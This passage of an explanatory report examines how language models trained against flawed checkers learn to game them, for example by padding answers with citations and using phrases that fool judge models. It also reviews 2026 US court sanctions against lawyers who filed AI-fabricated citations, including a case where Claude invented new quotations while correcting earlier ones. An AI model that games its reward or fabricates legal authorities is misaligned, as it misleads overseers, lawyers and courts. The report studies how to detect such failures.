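Hu and colleagues limited repetition by dropping a reward once progress on a separate test stalled. Their model ended with 4.27 citations per answer, compared with 12.46 for the model that kept the reward, and scored slightly higher on applying the right statutes. By the rough calculation above, it still wrote about one false citation per answer, no fewer than the model that kept the reward.

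Their broader comparison used all six of their extra rewards and an average score over many legal tasks:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Main reward and all extra rewards throughout | 0.7671 |
| Extra rewards retired one at a time | 0.7718 |
| Extra rewards retired, with the best version restored | 0.7786 |

Keeping every reward on was no better than using the main reward alone. Retiring rewards helped a little, but the differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change the ranking.

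The method works only if the separate test measures what the developer cares about. Hu and colleagues had court judgments with known outcomes and statutes to compare against. A developer training a model to write briefs would need lawyers to grade samples regularly. If a flawed citation check graded them instead, repetition would look like progress and the reward would stay on.

### Spot checks during training

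Moya and colleagues tested a way to correct the model during training. They audited a random sample of the answers that the flawed check had accepted, revealing whether each was correct, and adjusted each update to make the confirmed mistakes less likely. The adjustment left the growth in accepted answers roughly unchanged, so it shifted the model from accepted mistakes towards correct answers. The model got 95.2% of the digit tasks right when a quarter of the accepted answers were audited, compared with 2.2% without audits. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

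Partial auditing worked nearly as well as full auditing, which is encouraging. But the audits were always right, and all the mistakes on this task were of the same kind. Legal mistakes vary more, and a stronger checker would also make mistakes. If it shared the first checker's tendency to accept related cases, it would miss the same errors.

Human audits would be expensive. The training run in *Better Call Reward* produced about 15,000 responses. If the checker had accepted all of them and a quarter were audited, someone would have had to read about 3,800 responses and look up their citations.

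Occasional correct feedback may also be too little if the flaw is easy to exploit. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only stalled progress. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded word.

Developers can also train a judge to reject the tricks they discover. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time. This helps against known tricks, so developers would need to keep looking for new ones.

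### Evaluating with a different checker

A model that has learned to exploit a check will score well on it, so its developer needs a different check to measure the result. Baichuan-M3's developers used a more careful version of the system that had supplied the reward, which may miss the same errors. *Better Call Reward* reports this problem with a score designed to detect superficially impressive answers. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, and its average rose from 0.836 to 0.982, so close to the maximum of 1 that it could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

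Even a sound measure can hide the damage if it combines several quantities in one number. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules not used in training. The model that had learned to pad its explanations by citing nearly everything had the highest F1 score, 0.779, because most features in these explanations happened to count as relevant. The padding was visible only in the separate figures for precision and recall, where the model's precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest.

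A second language model may not be independent enough. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models trained to score well with a reasoning judge also fooled the separate judge that the researchers used as their standard. This fits Kohli's finding that nine judges provided only about two independent votes. A better test of a legal model would look up the citations in a database and have lawyers read a random sample of the cited opinions. It should also report the number of citations per answer, the number of distinct authorities and the share that support the point, both before and after training. This wouldn't stop the model from exploiting its reward, but the developer might notice this before lawyers used the model.

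## Automated checks in the hands of lawyers and courts

A checker that does well in tests can still do harm if lawyers skip reading the cases because it approved the citations. Several federal court orders from 2026 describe such failures in detail, because the judges made lawyers explain how they had checked their briefs.

### Three rounds of AI review

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a New York trademark lawsuit. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Within a week Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, told Feldman and the court that at least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist. Eight others were real but did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

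Questioned under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, used a tool called Paxton AI to check the brief's citations, and ran the brief through AI once more. He never checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association's library, but said he didn't have time. The judge said a quarter of his cases were fake, and he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

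Feldman also claimed that the automated review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Judge Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), found this explanation incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that he had used AI to generate the false citations and never verified them. Feldman's word is therefore the only evidence that the three rounds of review took place. Even if his account were true, she wrote, he would still have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read.

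If the reviews did take place, they can't have been three independent tests of whether the cases existed. If each of three independent reviews caught 80% of fabricated cases, only 0.8% would get past all three, so the 14 that remained would imply about 1,750 in the original draft. Feldman had told MacMull by email that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations and had not flagged the errors. More rounds of review add little if none of them involves looking up the cases.

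Feldman's next two filings also contained false citations. One attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. The other cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49", which does not exist. Page 49 of that volume is part of a criminal appeal. Feldman had meant a New York decision, *Himmelstein, McConnell, Gribben, Donoghue & Joseph, LLP v. Matthew Bender & Co.*, which he and other lawyers in the case had already cited correctly.

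To defend the citation, he sent the judge a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. It showed a real case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, but with a different reporter citation, 931 F. Supp. 2d 48. That case concerns credit reporting and does not mention the New York statute he was discussing. A checker that accepts similar names without comparing the citation numbers or reading the opinion could make the same mistake.

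On 5 February 2026 Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She will assess the damages later. On 9 October she awarded the lawyer who had reported the errors $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Feldman must pay this himself. The judge noted that he had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect it directly (Eslinger, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, 2026).

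### Sending the errors back to the model

Herbert Brooks sued the retailer Lowe's after he tripped in a Louisiana store. His lawyer, Paul Wilkins, had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found that some of the quotations were invented. Wilkins pointed out the errors to Claude, asked for a corrected version, and filed it without reading it, but it also contained false quotations. *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the order of 18 May in which Judge Jerry Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000. Edwards gave Wilkins credit for his candour but stressed that Wilkins already knew the risk.

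The judge had found the errors himself while ruling on an earlier motion. A page that the brief cited for a rule of evidence was about sanctions, so he checked the other citations. Edwards (2026), in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, listed seven quotations that do not appear in the cited opinions. Some differed by a single word, such as "policy" for "purpose" or "tortfeasor" for "defendant". Every case on his list was real, so looking up the cases in a database would not have revealed the errors, but searching the opinions for the quoted words would have revealed all seven.

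The clerk's check worked, but afterwards the same model that had made the errors was used to correct them, and nobody compared the new version with the court opinions. Different models share many of their errors, and a model that revises its own draft is probably an even weaker second check. In Feldman's account too, each new review was automated and nobody opened the cited cases.

Lawyers who use a specialised legal product still need to check its output. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defence lawyer, Steven Howe, had staff upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to produce a first draft. He said that he then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026). They found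 three quotations that did not appear in the genuine authorities cited for them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Westlaw has one of the fullest collections of American law, so gaps in a free database can't explain these errors.

In February, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). One possible reason is that checking that cited cases exist removes many fabricated cases but doesn't detect these other errors. Newer models may also invent fewer cases. But fabricated cases still reach courts, as Feldman's brief shows.

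### The duty to read each case

In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, wrote for the court that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". This standard, taken from the 2025 California decision *Noland v. Land of the Free*, applies whether or not the citation came from AI. Citing one fake case can be enough for a sanction, even if the other cases in the brief are real.

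This duty doesn't depend on whether the lawyer used AI. Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations* points out that the court never determined whether Irion and Egli had used it. In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a trial court held that the lawyer's duty and the standards for sanctions are the same with or without AI.

Under this standard, a lawyer must read each cited case, but software can lawfully do almost all the other work of checking citations. It can extract the citations, fetch each opinion, open it at the cited page, compare the quotation word for word, and check the final draft for typing errors. None of these judges objected to AI itself, and Failla wrote that she does not oppose its use in research and writing.

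The duty limits how much time a checker can save. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 66 of 1,000 citations, so a reader who trusted it could skip the other 934. A lawyer who follows *Whiting* can't skip them. The checker can still help that lawyer catch errors, but it can save time only by finding the cases faster. Opponents and court clerks have not vouched for the brief, so they can use the flags to decide what to read first.

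It's less clear whether the lawyer who signs must do all the reading. Bush asks for "a lawyer", which could include a colleague. Wilkins promised that a person with a law degree would do a final check of every citation and quotation, and Edwards commended his remedial measures. But lawyers can't assume that a colleague has checked. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes a Kansas case in which a federal judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000. One had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three had signed off on AI-generated documents without checking them.

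A clean report from a checker may not protect a lawyer either. Failla could sanction Feldman on her own initiative only if he had acted in bad faith, and a sensible check might help rebut such a finding. Feldman's checks counted against him because he knew his methods were flawed and used them anyway. The Sixth Circuit relied partly on Rule 38 of the appellate rules, which doesn't require bad faith, so even an unintentionally frivolous appeal can lead to an order to pay the other side's costs.

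Lawyers' accounts of their own manual checking can be unreliable too. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the lawyer Tricia Lindsay swore that she manually checks case names and numbers against legal databases and confirms that the cases support her points. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein rejected as obviously false the suggestion that she had done so in this case, because looking up any of the fabricated citations would have exposed it at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports that he fined her $2,500.

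The *Whiting* judges ordered Irion and Egli to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. The lawyers refused and called the order void. The court made each of them pay $15,000, and ordered them to reimburse their opponents' legal fees and pay double costs. A highlighted copy is better evidence than a checker's green mark, because anyone can compare it with the brief.

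### Does approval make people check less?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether lawyers read cases less carefully after a citation checker finds no problems. The court orders can't answer this question, because they cover only failures that someone noticed. They also don't show what the lawyers would have done without the tools. Feldman, who was short of time, might not have read the cases even without them.

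A simple model shows how much checking a lawyer can give up before a tool does more harm than good. Let $h$ be the share of false citations that a lawyer catches without a tool, $r$ the checker's recall, and $h'$ the share of the checker's misses that the lawyer still catches. If the lawyer deals correctly with every flag, the checker reduces the number of errors filed when

$$(1-r)(1-h') < 1-h$$

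Suppose that a careful lawyer catches 90% of false citations unaided. The table uses the recall of the illustrative checker and of two agents on the Princeton test set:

| Checker | Recall | Share of its misses the lawyer must still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84% | 36% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 73% |

A checker's effect depends heavily on who uses it. All three checkers make the brief worse if a careful lawyer stops reading altogether, but they would improve the brief of a careless lawyer who catches only half the errors unaided, even if that lawyer then read nothing. A careful lawyer could also catch less than the required share of the errors a checker misses without becoming lazier, because those errors are often subtle ones that people miss too.

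The CriticGPT experiments provide some indirect evidence from computer code. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments removed some of the bugs it had invented, but they caught only about as many real bugs as it had caught alone. They may have relied on the model, or the remaining bugs may have been too hard for them.

### When the checker accuses an honest brief

False alarms can also reach a court as accusations. In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, the company Roc Nation complained that an opposing lawyer, Blackburn, had filed citations that appeared to be hallucinated. Blackburn did not dispute that seventeen of his quotations differed from the wording of the cited cases, but he called them paraphrases. He then accused Roc Nation of forty inaccurate quotations, relying partly on a citation-verification tool.

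The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026) reproduces one of these accusations. The tool had found no match in *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co.* for a quotation about a lawsuit filed to extort a settlement. Roc Nation replied that it had attributed the words to *Byrne v. Nezhat*, and had mentioned *Bridge* only because that later decision had undone part of *Byrne* on other grounds.

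Roc Nation blamed hallucinations by the tool, but this example looks more like a failure to parse the citation. The quotation is not in *Bridge*, so the tool may have correctly searched the wrong opinion. Lawyers often add a case's later history to its citation, and a checker has to identify which of the named cases is the source of the quotation. Blackburn could have found the mistake by reading Roc Nation's motion. Instead, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Willis had to verify the quotations and citations herself.

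A court that ran a checker on every filing would often see such false alarms, because small error rates add up over a brief. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a brief with 20 correct citations has an 18% chance of at least one flag at a false alarm rate of 1%, and a 64% chance at 5%. At 10%, roughly the share of real citations that CourtListener could not match, the chance is 88%. But the false alarms would fall mainly on briefs that cite many unpublished decisions, so fewer filers would be flagged than under independence, though some would be flagged almost every time.

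If the court demanded an explanation for every flag, most of the people it questioned could be honest. To avoid this, a clerk or judge would have to open the cited case before sending an order, so even a free checker would take up the court's time.

### Who would benefit from wider use

Courts already do much of this checking by hand. Mondaq's *Click, Copy, Counsel?* reports that the false citations in *Farris* took significant judicial resources and delayed the defendant's appeal. The Sixth Circuit denied the lawyer, Howe, payment for his work on the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. In *Whiting*, the judges compiled an appendix of the false statements. An automated checker with a low rate of false alarms could direct clerks to the doubtful citations in a long brief and leave more time for the rest of the case.

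People without lawyers might gain the most from automated checks. They are less likely to recognise an implausible citation, and many have no access to a commercial database. A free look-up before filing would warn them about some fabricated cases in time to remove them. The same look-up run by the court after filing could hurt them, because they may be unable to prove that a flagged case is real.

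Feldman raised this problem in his own defence, complaining that not everyone has access to the "walled garden" of Westlaw or Lexis. According to a letter from the Law Office of Steven A. Feldman (2025), an opinion cited by another lawyer did not appear on the public docket as cited, and a copy supplied by that lawyer's colleague confirmed that the date in the Westlaw citation was wrong. Failla accepted that access to unreported cases is a real difficulty but called it a red herring here. The *Himmelstein* decision Feldman needed was in an official reporter, and his opponents' brief cited it correctly.

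She responded to the access problem by saying that Feldman should not have cited anything he could not verify. That rule prevents false citations, but people without a subscription have to give up real unpublished decisions that a better-funded opponent can cite. An order like the one in *Whiting*, which required copies from Westlaw or Lexis, would also cost them more to obey. A court that adopted a checker could reduce this disadvantage by looking up flagged cases in its own paid databases before asking the filer for proof.

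### Errors in judges' own orders

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, also failed to verify AI output and issued rulings with errors in unrelated cases, according to Straight Arrow News. Rule 11 covers papers that lawyers and parties present to a court, not the court's own orders. The parties can point out an error, but the ruling binds them until the judge corrects it.

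A judge who cites a fake case by mistake could mislead automated checkers that treat a citation in a court document as evidence that the case exists. Judges who cite fake cases in sanctions orders explain that the cases are fake, but a mistaken citation comes with no such warning.

### Courts and their rules

No court appears to have published a test of an automated citation checker on the filings it receives. In the cases above, people mostly found the errors by reading the brief and opening the cited opinions. Sometimes an odd detail alerted them, such as the file name in *Farris* or the second, largely duplicate introduction that MacMull noticed in Feldman's brief. In *Flycatcher*, a Google search traced the false *Mata* quotation to the law firm's article.

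A court could test a checker without exposing anyone to a false accusation by running it on old filings. Clerks would need to look up every citation, including those the software passed, because otherwise its misses would remain hidden. The court could then count both the misses and the false alarms. It should report the results separately for people without lawyers, whose briefs may cite different sources.

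The 2026 decisions mostly apply rules that predate chatbots. Trial judges rely on Rule 11 and on a court's inherent power to punish misconduct. The Sixth Circuit combined that power with Rule 38, which by itself allows only costs and legal fees. The Fifth Circuit has not adopted a rule specific to generative AI, and in *Fletcher v. Experian*, Elrod (2026) dealt with unsupported quotations and citations under the court's existing powers.

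The State Bar of California published advice on AI in 2023, and the American Bar Association followed in 2024 with a formal opinion calling for human oversight and fact-checking. The *Farris* judges also listed duties for lawyers who use AI, including validating its output, protecting clients' confidential information and adopting firm-wide policies. This guidance tells lawyers to check the output but does not set a maximum error rate for the software they might use to do it.

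The Sixth Circuit has no local rule requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. But *Whiting* established that a court can order lawyers to say whether they used AI and how they checked their citations, and that they can't refuse by claiming that their work is confidential. If judges regularly asked which tool a lawyer had used and what it had reported, the answers would help show how commercial checkers fail in practice. They wouldn't give an error rate, because courts would mostly ask lawyers whose citations had already turned out to be false.
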